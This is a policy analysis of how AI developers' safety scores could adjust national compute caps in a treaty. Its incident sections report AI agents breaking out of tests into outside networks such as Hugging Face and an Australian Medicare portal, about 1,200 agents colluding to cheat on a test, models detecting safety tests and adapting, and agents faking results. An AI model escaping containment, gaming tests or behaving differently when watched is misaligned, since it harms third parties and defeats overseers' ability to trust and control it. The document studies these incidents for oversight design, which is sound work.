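Some of the indicators would be awkward in a treaty, such as whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. A government could fairly object if it were given heavier duties because a company had ignored a questionnaire. The letter grades can also mislead. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between editions, but its score dropped by only 0.03 from the 2.31 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

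SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, rates only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so companies can dispute specific ones. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

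Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an Emirati company, at 24%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only a little over half. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, and a treaty body would need to rule out that kind of connection. SaferAI had updated its ratings by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored.

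The third rating, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), measures how much companies disclose about their models, from training data to effects after release. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The graders came from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that one grader joined Google after the scores were final. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, using an AI agent to search for anything they had missed.

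The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. These were still the latest scores in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) ("Transparency of AI companies plummets from 58 to 40 points"). But Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models graded, and both companies have released several generations since. A company can also document weak safeguards thoroughly or disclose little about strong ones, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean its models are the safest.

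### How the same companies compare

The table puts the first two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Transparency Index, it ranks the six companies that have been in every edition since 2023. xAI is not among them because it joined in 2025.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.62 | 0.34 | 2nd of 6 |
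| OpenAI | 0.53 | 0.33 | 5th of 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.47 | 0.20 | 3rd or 4th of 6 |
| Meta | 0.31 | 0.21 | 6th of 6 |
| xAI | 0.15 | 0.16 | Joint last of all 13 |

Among these five, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI agree on the top two, and both place xAI last. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that leave it free to decide later. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in ratings that also count published research and test results.

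OpenAI does much worse on transparency than on the other two ratings. Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but they are now the bottom two of the six, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Scores may have fallen generally partly because the graders made several indicators stricter in 2025.

The two organisations' scores would lead to quite different discounts. A developer with 60 units of compute and a maximum discount of 0.5 would have an adjusted figure of 41.4 units if it had Anthropic's score from the Future of Life Institute, and 49.8 if it had Anthropic's score from SaferAI. Neither organisation designed its scale for this purpose or claims that a score of 0.6 means twice the safety of 0.3. A treaty body would have to establish how much each step on the scale reduces risk, which nobody has done so far.

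A company can also score well or badly depending on which of its models raters test and for which danger. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, published in December 2026. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes instead of completing its tasks as intended 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time.

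### Mehta's testing hours and robustness score

Mehta, whose exposure-weighted compute measure appeared earlier, proposes two further measures that come closer to developer practice. The first, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the time that experts spend attacking a model to find its weaknesses:

weighted hours = hours × independence × access, added up over all testers

Independence is at most 1, with lower values for testers who are closer to the company. Access is 1 for testers who can examine the model's inner workings, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those who can send it unusually large numbers of queries and 0.2 for those with ordinary access. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and applies them to the invented Model X:

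| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The illustrative minimum for a model this powerful is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X falls 412 short. The company could make up the difference with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, or with 412 hours from fully independent testers with full access. It could also give the national institute full access, which would raise the weight of each hour of the same work from 0.4 to 1. The measure therefore gives a company a good reason to give outsiders access.

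However, the formula counts testers' effort but not what they find. If they spent 1,000 hours uncovering serious faults that the company never fixed, the total would still go up. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model isn't always safer, and treats a low total mainly as a sign of uncertainty. The formula also leaves out the testers' skill. Repeating old tests adds hours, although Mehta would discount duplicated work in a trial of the scheme.

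The second measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, rates from 0 to 1 how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to manipulate it or give it long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. They check whether it keeps refusing dangerous requests, follows its policies and uses its tools with restraint. Model X scores 0.62, below an illustrative minimum of 0.75, because it refuses dangerous requests consistently when tested with fixed prompts but less consistently during long tasks.

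This score is closer to what a treaty body wants to know, but a model could score well by consistently following a lax policy. It also doesn't measure whether thieves could steal the model or whether managers would delay a release. A score of 0.62 could come from small lapses everywhere or from one dangerous weakness, and the two need different precautions.

Mehta treats the two measures separately instead of averaging them. Either too few hours of testing or too low a robustness score leads to stricter controls, so a company can't make up for an erratic model by testing it more. Model X's company would have to stop the model from writing to its production software until an independent audit, and could not add users or tools in the meantime.

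### Who supplies the evidence

Outside raters depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume official company reports are truthful. It cannot rate how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. This gap is serious for a treaty because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring.

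Bad practice is also hard to distinguish from silence. Mistral came last in the index and didn't answer the survey. It told AFP, the French news agency, that the index's framework didn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so its objection is fair for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model. But losing that control also removes some safeguards, and a risk score should reflect that.

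Companies have become less willing to help the raters. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of the companies that the Transparency Index team contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. So far, these ratings affect little more than reputations. If they determined how many chips a country could run, its government would also have an interest in what its companies disclosed.

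Testing a model directly avoids some of this dependence, but the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In December 2026 OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline credited to The Decoder on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. If these models behave better in tests than in ordinary use, a robustness score will overstate their safety, and more testing of the same kind won't correct it. The problem would be worst for the newest models, which are usually those a treaty most needs to score accurately.

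### Promises that companies withdrew

An accurate score can go out of date in a day if a developer changes its policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included commitments to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to Mehta. By late May the policy had reached version 3.3.

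Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do, the Future of Life Institute found. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place.

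The change barely affected Anthropic's overall score, which was 2.67 in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The experts criticised the change and asked Anthropic to reverse it, but they also liked the framework's detail and its commitment to outside audits, which may have made up for the lost pledge. Such trade-offs are reasonable in a general report card, but in a treaty they could let a state keep its discount after its leading developer had withdrawn the promise that mattered most in an emergency.

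Developers sometimes drop a safety commitment before it takes effect. A draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of its abilities and test results), although it had committed to sharing such results.

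### From several companies to one country

Adding up each developer's adjusted compute, as in the earlier permit example, amounts to averaging the developers' scores by compute. Suppose three developers have 50, 30 and 20 units and score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted average is:

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.60

With a maximum discount of 0.5, the country's safety factor is 0.70 and its 100 units count as 70. If the treaty uses the lowest score instead, the factor is 0.95 and the units count as 95.

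The weighted average suits harms that happen often and separately, such as fraud or small cyberattacks, because these harms add up. The three developers contribute 30, 21 and 19 of the 70 units. One careless company raises the total, but the other companies' precautions still prevent harm.

A catastrophe that a single developer could cause is different. Say the three developers have a 0.1%, 0.2% and 5% chance of causing one in a given year. If the chances are independent, the country's total risk is:

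1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.95) ≈ 5.3%

Even if the first two developers became perfectly safe, the risk would still be 5%. An average of the three chances, weighted by compute, would be only about 1.1%, because the careless developer has a fifth of the chips. The lowest safety score is a much better guide here, provided that a low score means a far higher chance of catastrophe.

The lowest score is a poor guide if the careless developer has no model capable of causing a catastrophe. A start-up with a few hundred chips and no safety staff could make the whole country lose its discount. Negotiators could avoid this by counting only developers whose models pass a capability threshold. If the third developer fell below the threshold, the lowest remaining score would be 0.6.

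The rule also changes which improvements a government wants:

| Change | Reduction under the weighted average | Reduction under the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| First developer improves from 0.8 to 0.9 | 2.5 units | None |
| Third developer improves from 0.1 to 0.6 | 5 units | 25 units |
| Third developer moves abroad with its 20 units | 19 units | 39 units |

Using the lowest score pushes a government to deal with its worst developer, which is sensible if catastrophe is the main worry. But the easiest way to do that may be to encourage the developer to leave. Its departure would cut the country's measured contribution by 39 units, although the same company would be running the same chips somewhere else. Under the weighted average, the measured contribution would fall only by what the developer was contributing. A treaty could remove the incentive to encourage departures by counting a departing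 developer towards its old country for several years.

The choice between averaging companies' scores and using the lowest would matter a great deal to Washington and Beijing. The Future of Life Institute rates five American companies, if Google DeepMind counts as American, and three Chinese ones. If companies are weighted equally, because nobody publishes reliable shares of compute, the American average is 0.41 and the Chinese average is 0.17. With a maximum discount of 0.5, those averages give safety factors of 0.79 and 0.91. The lowest scores, xAI's 0.15 and DeepSeek's 0.11, give factors of 0.92 and 0.95. That removes most of the American advantage, so American negotiators would presumably argue for the average.

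A treaty could use both rules. The average score would be fairer for dividing a bill, while the lowest score among developers with sufficiently dangerous models would be safer for deciding whether a country may exceed a cap.

### Practice that the law doesn't require

A voluntary safeguard works as well as a compulsory one as long as the company keeps it in place. If the metric is meant to reflect actual risk, the country should therefore get some credit for it. Otherwise a country with cautious companies and few laws would look more dangerous than it is.

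But the government can't promise that the company will continue its safety practices, as the withdrawn pause pledges show. It would also get credit for decisions that other people made, and so would have less reason to turn them into law.

Companies' safety grades can also reflect their country's regulation. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts background on Chinese regulation, and it says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect that regulation. If a treaty body scored China's rules and then added these companies' grades, it would count some of the same precautions twice. But if it scored only the rules, it could miss poor safety practice. Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, got the lowest grade of all, even though the EU has some of the world's most demanding AI law.

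Whether to credit voluntary practice should depend on what the figure is used for. Suppose State A scores 0.8 for what its developers actually do, but would score only 0.3 for what its law requires. Full credit lowers its figure to 36, as before, while crediting only what the law requires lowers it to 51. If the figure determines an annual fee, 36 is fair, because the fee covers a year in which the precautions were in place, and next year's fee can rise if the companies drop them. If the figure determines compliance with the cap of 40, A could run 66.7 units with full credit but only 47.1 under the stricter rule. The extra chips would still be there if the companies later dropped their precautions, so for a cap it is much safer to credit only what the law requires.

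Some laws make voluntary promises partly binding. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation. The developer can also rewrite the framework, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise less. Many frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A country would have a stronger claim to credit if its law required companies to give notice, perhaps a year, before weakening a safeguard. The treaty body could then lower the score before the change took effect.

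### What outsiders would need to see

Raters would need full access to the models companies actually use, including unreleased ones they run internally, to study how a model produces its answers as well as the answers. They would also need records of how these models behave in everyday work, with users' private information removed. If a model is much more careful in tests than the records show it to be in everyday work, the raters should base its score on the records.

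Inspectors need to assess security on site, because a company can't publish the details of its defences without helping attackers. They could check who can copy the model weights and whether the company would notice an attempt. They should also see the minutes of release decisions, because a framework that requires a delay when a test goes badly deserves little credit if managers have overruled it each time.

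Staff may know about failures that no document records, so raters need to be able to interview them without managers present. That requires legal protection for staff. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

Companies shouldn't choose or pay the testers whose findings set the score, because a tester who depends on a developer for contracts may hesitate to fail it. For this reason, the institute asked companies in its latest survey about their financial and governance ties to outside testers. A treaty fund could pay the testers instead and assign them at random from an approved list. For the compute measure, Mehta would have each company publish its own estimate next to one based on standard rules, with audits and penalties for serious misreporting. The same arrangement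 could work for safety scores and would resemble the checks that regulators place on banks' own risk models.

Rival governments would be reluctant to open their best models to each other's experts. Testers from countries that both sides accept could work on the developer's premises and take away only the scores they gave and their reasons. These testers would still learn valuable secrets, and the United States and China might refuse even this arrangement. Without such access, a treaty body could use scores of developers' safety practice to decide which laboratories to visit first, since a mistake there would waste some inspectors' time, but the scores would give it little basis for letting a country run more chips.

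## Whether domestic oversight lowers the risk that reaches other countries

Even a perfectly reliable safety score might justify only a small reduction in a country's measured contribution. A treaty on AI risk is meant to limit harm to other countries, and a state's precautions may protect its own citizens better than foreigners, or prevent some ways of causing harm but not others.

### Four routes across the border

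Loss of control means a system acts against its developer's wishes, for example by breaking out of a test and into someone else's network. It starts inside a laboratory, where a regulator has the most power. The regulator can require companies to isolate risky tests, monitor their models and stop training when something goes wrong. But a capable model can escape isolation, and the regulator may have no authority over a foreign contractor that runs the tests.

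Misuse is easiest to prevent when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because a government can require the company to refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusive customers. People in other countries benefit only if the rules also cover services sold abroad, but China's rules on generative AI, for example, apply to services offered to the public in China. A criminal refused by one country's models can also turn to another country's, in which case the first country's contribution to the danger falls by more than the total danger does.

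A regulator can inspect how well a developer protects its models from theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. A law could require these steps, though a foreign intelligence service might still get in.

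When a company releases a model openly, a regulator can act only before the weights are published, by demanding tests or a delay. After that, anyone in any country can remove the safeguards.

Suppose State A's oversight halves the risk from the first three routes, which account for 60% of the total, but does not reduce the risk from open release. These shares are invented because nobody has measured them for any country.

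| Route | Share of A's risk | Reduction from oversight | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 25% | Half | 12.5% |
| Misuse of a hosted system | 25% | Half | 12.5% |
| Theft | 10% | Half | 5% |
| Open release | 40% | None | 40% |
| Total | 100% | | 70% |

A's true factor is 0.7. A scorer who saw good results in the laboratories and assumed that they applied everywhere would assign 0.5, and A's 60 units would count as 30 instead of 42. In general:

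true factor = 1 − the sum of (share of risk × reduction) over all routes

The same law can therefore justify different discounts in different countries. If a state's developers publish most of their models and open release accounts for 80% of its risk, a law that halves the rest gives a true factor of only 0.9. The factor can also change while the law stays the same. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. If that raised open release from 40% to 60% of A's risk, A's true factor would rise from 0.7 to 0.8.

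### The breaches of 2026

Of the four routes, loss of control has the best recent evidence. In 2026, several companies admitted that models being trained or tested had broken into the systems of organisations not involved in the work.

OpenAI's agents began their main intrusion into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, investigators linked it to the attack the next day, and the company announced the link on 21 July. OpenAI could have acted much sooner, because in late May one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed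 to act on several such signs.

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the break-in and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused some training for two weeks. According to OpenAI, a significant number of other jobs were still paused later that month, until they could meet stricter security requirements. These pauses were largely the company's own decision, because California's AI safety law did not cover the break-in and it was unclear whether the EU's did.

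The best outside check came from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents that had been cheating together on the test, of which 700 joined the attack. But Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI had defined the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warning signs in May and June.

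The clearest case of harm crossing a border is the breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government gave to parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed a public inbox. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. The agent saw no patient records, but it did retrieve non-public data.

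Australia had no AI safety law to apply, and an early ministerial briefing said the breach had no regulatory implications. Its cybercrime law does prohibit computer intrusion, and a task force is considering whether OpenAI broke it, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Australia therefore depended on an American company's willingness to search its own records and admit what it found.

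OpenAI paused training for two weeks before it warned Australia. It later began monitoring training in real time and notifying victims before it had all the facts. It told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That was much faster than the earlier 83 days, and Australia did not yet have any law requiring such reports. The change is evidence that pressure from the country harmed can alter a developer's behaviour, whatever the developer's own government does.

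Anthropic started looking for similar cases because of OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began its review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified a testing partner and the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

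In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its original search had missed. It also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. It now says that its models reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and took reckless actions to complete their tasks. A scorer who relied on the July account would have marked Anthropic down for security but might have missed the problem with the models.

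Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the testing company, Irregular, told Google about the breaches at the end of July. Google made sure the victims knew but decided it didn't need to tell the public, because the model had stopped without causing damage. It confirmed the breaches in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Meta has also disclosed a case, which it said involved neither an escape from a secure test nor an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Neither report mentions a pause at Google or Meta.

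| Developer | First to find the breach | Delay | What the developer paused or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Hugging Face | 10 days until OpenAI's announcement | Some training for two weeks, other work for longer |
| OpenAI (Medicare) | OpenAI | 83 days until it told Australia | Real-time monitoring, faster warnings |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Over three months from the earliest case in its July account | Cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments |
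| Google | Irregular | About four months until public confirmation | No pause reported |
| Meta | Not reported | Not reported | No pause reported |

In the cases where the discoverer is known, regulators in the developer's country never found the breach first. A reporting law might have shortened the delays and could also help other countries. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and Irregular warned Google only after learning of the attack on Hugging Face.

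More government testing won't necessarily mean fewer incidents. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. A country that tests dangerous models thoroughly may learn more about them but add some risk in the process.

### Why open companies look worse than silent ones

All the developers in these cases are American, so the cases cannot show that one country's oversight works better than another's. The absence of similar reports from China could mean that Chinese models caused no breaches, or that breaches occurred but nobody found or disclosed them.

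Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by one outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a supply-chain problem rather than four independent failures. Irregular built the tests in the three cases Anthropic reported in July, as well as those at Google and Meta. It is an Israeli company, so a score for American oversight might not cover it.

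Models under the same law can also differ widely. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Anthropic models. A regulator could get credit for that improvement even though only the models had changed.

Breaches are rare enough that luck also matters. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A smaller company with the same risk per run that did only 10,000 runs would expect 0.43 harmful ones and have a 65% chance of seeing none. This calculation is too simple because it treats the runs as independent, and four of the six harmful runs attacked the same organisation.

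The more a company searches for incidents, the more it finds. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Google was one of the few leading developers with no disclosed security lapse until September, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). In August, ranking the companies by how few incidents they had admitted would have put Google near the top, although its model's breaches had happened three months earlier.

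Suppose one developer has 10 breaches, finds 8 and publishes all 8. Another has 20, finds 5 and publishes 2. Judged by published breaches, the first looks four times as dangerous, although it had half as many. A treaty that lowered safety scores for every reported incident would penalize the first developer for finding and reporting more of its breaches.

### Aviation audits and accidents

Other fields, such as aviation, have had longer to compare oversight scores with results. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) asks several hundred questions about each state's aviation laws, technical staff, licensing and inspections, and scores the state by the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. These scores can be compared with accident rates because aviation authorities and airlines count both flights and crashes.

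Regions with lower audit scores tend to have more accidents per flight, as supporters of the audits would expect. African states have some of the lowest average scores, and African airlines had 6.38 accidents per million flights in 2023, against 0.80 worldwide, according to the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. But the African rate was 10.88 in 2022 and 10.59 in 2024, and audit scores don't vary that much from year to year. African airlines make only about a million flights a year, so a difference of about four accidents accounts for the swing.

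The regional comparison also can't separate the effect of oversight from that of wealth. Poorer countries tend to have fewer inspectors, but also older aircraft and fewer navigation aids. A fairer test would compare states with similar incomes and fleets, using oversight scores from before the accidents and at least ten years of data.

For a small state, five years without an accident is weak evidence of good aviation oversight. ICAO's worldwide rate was 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024. At a rate of 2, a state with 100,000 departures a year would expect one accident every five years, and would have a 37% chance of getting through five years without any. At twice that rate, the chance would still be 14%.

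Aviation also shows how hard it is to decide whose oversight failed. Indonesia raised its score from about 50% in 2016 to about 80% in 2017. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people, and five months later another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The causes included a flawed flight-control system. The US regulator had approved the aircraft after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. Statistics that sort accidents by the airline's country count the crashes against Indonesia and Ethiopia. An AI treaty that sorted incidents by the victim's country would have the same flaw, because it would count the Medicare breach as a failure of Australian oversight alone.

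### Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19 deaths

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world, so nobody could have adjusted its scores to fit how countries fared in the pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 140 questions about preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th with 54.

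By the end of 2021 the United States had reported about 2,500 COVID-19 deaths per million people and New Zealand about 10. The index also did poorly in studies of many countries. Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between its scores and COVID-19 mortality, and Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores tended to have a greater burden of disease.

Two things could have produced that result even if preparation saved lives. First, the countries with high scores tend to have older populations, and before vaccines, COVID-19 killed about 0.06% of infected 30-year-olds and 1% of infected 60-year-olds. Second, a country with good laboratories identifies more of its COVID-19 deaths. Governments had reported about 5.9 million deaths by the end of 2021, while the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated 18.2 million excess deaths, meaning deaths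 above the number expected without the pandemic, and the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million.

The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) corrected for these problems by using estimated infections and adjusting death rates for age. Comparing 177 countries up to September 2021, they still found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and infection or death rates. Trust was a better predictor. They estimated that the world would have had about 40% fewer infections if people everywhere had trusted one another as much as people did in the country at the 75th percentile for trust. The index had largely measured plans and facilities, and people's willingness to follow advice seems to have mattered at least as much.

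Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion. After adjusting for each country's age structure and income, they found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality, based on IHME's estimates of excess deaths. But the result disappeared when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths.

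The choice of outcome measure could determine whether AI oversight appears to work. Comparing countries by the incidents that companies report would probably repeat the error of the early COVID-19 studies, making well-supervised countries look worse because they find more incidents.

### Data for testing AI oversight scores

A fair test would start with scores fixed before the incidents happened and a common definition of an incident that included attempts as well as successful breaches. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. These failures are quite different, and faking a result may harm nobody abroad, so each record would need to include the type of failure and its severity.

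Records would also need the dates when the incident happened, when it was discovered, and when the victim learned of it. They should name the countries of the developer, the tester, the computers and the victim, so that analysts could try different ways of assigning responsibility. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with broad access to models and training data. That would help correct early accounts like Anthropic's.

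Companies would have to report how much their agents did, in runs or hours, because ten incidents in a million runs is a thousand times the rate of ten in a billion. They would also have to report how capable the models were and which safeguards were on. Companies should say how many records they searched and how, even when they found no incidents.

The hardest measure to obtain is an equivalent of excess deaths, one that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. A treaty body could place decoy websites and databases in many countries and count how often AI agents tried to enter them. Tracing an agent to its developer would be difficult, but companies could help by signing their agents' traffic in a way outsiders can check. Decoys would provide little information about theft or open release, which need their own measures, such as independent security tests and counts of attacks that used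 downloaded models.

Even with good records, researchers would need time to find out whether strict oversight reduces incidents. Suppose it halves the incident rate, and two groups of developers do the same amount of work, one under strict oversight and the other under weak oversight. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 70 comparable incidents, roughly 23 under strict oversight and 47 under weak oversight. They would need more if incidents came in clusters, as they did in 2026.

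Because so few countries have frontier developers, comparing the same developers before and after a change in the law may work better than comparing countries. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Australia is considering mandatory incident reporting. Reported incidents will probably rise after such laws even if the real number falls, so researchers would need a baseline from the decoy counts before the laws take effect.

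## Whether rewards change safety practice or only the scores

A government that wants a bigger discount can make its AI developers safer or only make them look safer. Making them look safer is usually quicker, since a ministry can publish a rulebook in weeks but needs years to train inspectors. There is little evidence from AI policy about which a discount would encourage, because the one similar rule never came into use. Better evidence comes from banking, business regulation, car insurance and pollution control.

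### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden presidency, the US Commerce Department published a rule that let foreign governments obtain more chips by promising to guard them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put no cap on 18 allies and largely kept advanced chips from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country was allowed a total of 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, equal to about 50,000 of the most advanced chips of the time. Once a country reached that limit, officials would normally refuse further licences.

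A government could raise its allowance by up to 100%, to about 100,000 chips. According to a White House summary, it would have to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security with the United States. The rule published in the Federal Register requires the government to commit to protecting advanced chips consistent with US national security interests. US officials would decide whether the commitment was good enough.

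Doubling a cap has the same effect as a perfect safety score in the earlier examples. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could have earned a doubled cap by giving assurances. None of the conditions amounted to AI safety regulation, so a country that had never tested a model or licensed a training run could have qualified.

A country could also get more chips without promising anything. Each buyer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without their counting towards the cap. Thirty buyers could therefore have imported about 51,000 chips in a year, as many as the government would have gained from a deal with Washington.

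The larger reward went to companies. A data centre operator in a capped country could apply for an allowance separate from the national one. This company allowance rose to about 5.1 billion units by 2027, more than six times the basic national cap. In return, the operator had to meet requirements on ownership, data security, supply chains and staff, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Outsiders can check such measures more easily than a diplomatic assurance, and the company that paid for them would have received the chips. But the measures mainly protected chips and models from theft and diversion, and did not make a model any safer to use.

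Nobody found out whether either reward worked. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Diffusion Rule therefore shows how someone might design a national reward, but not what governments would do to get it.

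An earlier bargain did change conduct. The Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for access to Nvidia chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). The negotiations took months and concerned things an inspector can see, such as whether Huawei servers are still installed. It is much harder to see whether a company would cancel a profitable release after a bad safety test.

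### The rule that replaced it

The Commerce Department formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The replacement contains the new limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials think the risk of diversion is high. Officials will decide each application individually, considering US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well it coordinates with the department on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026).

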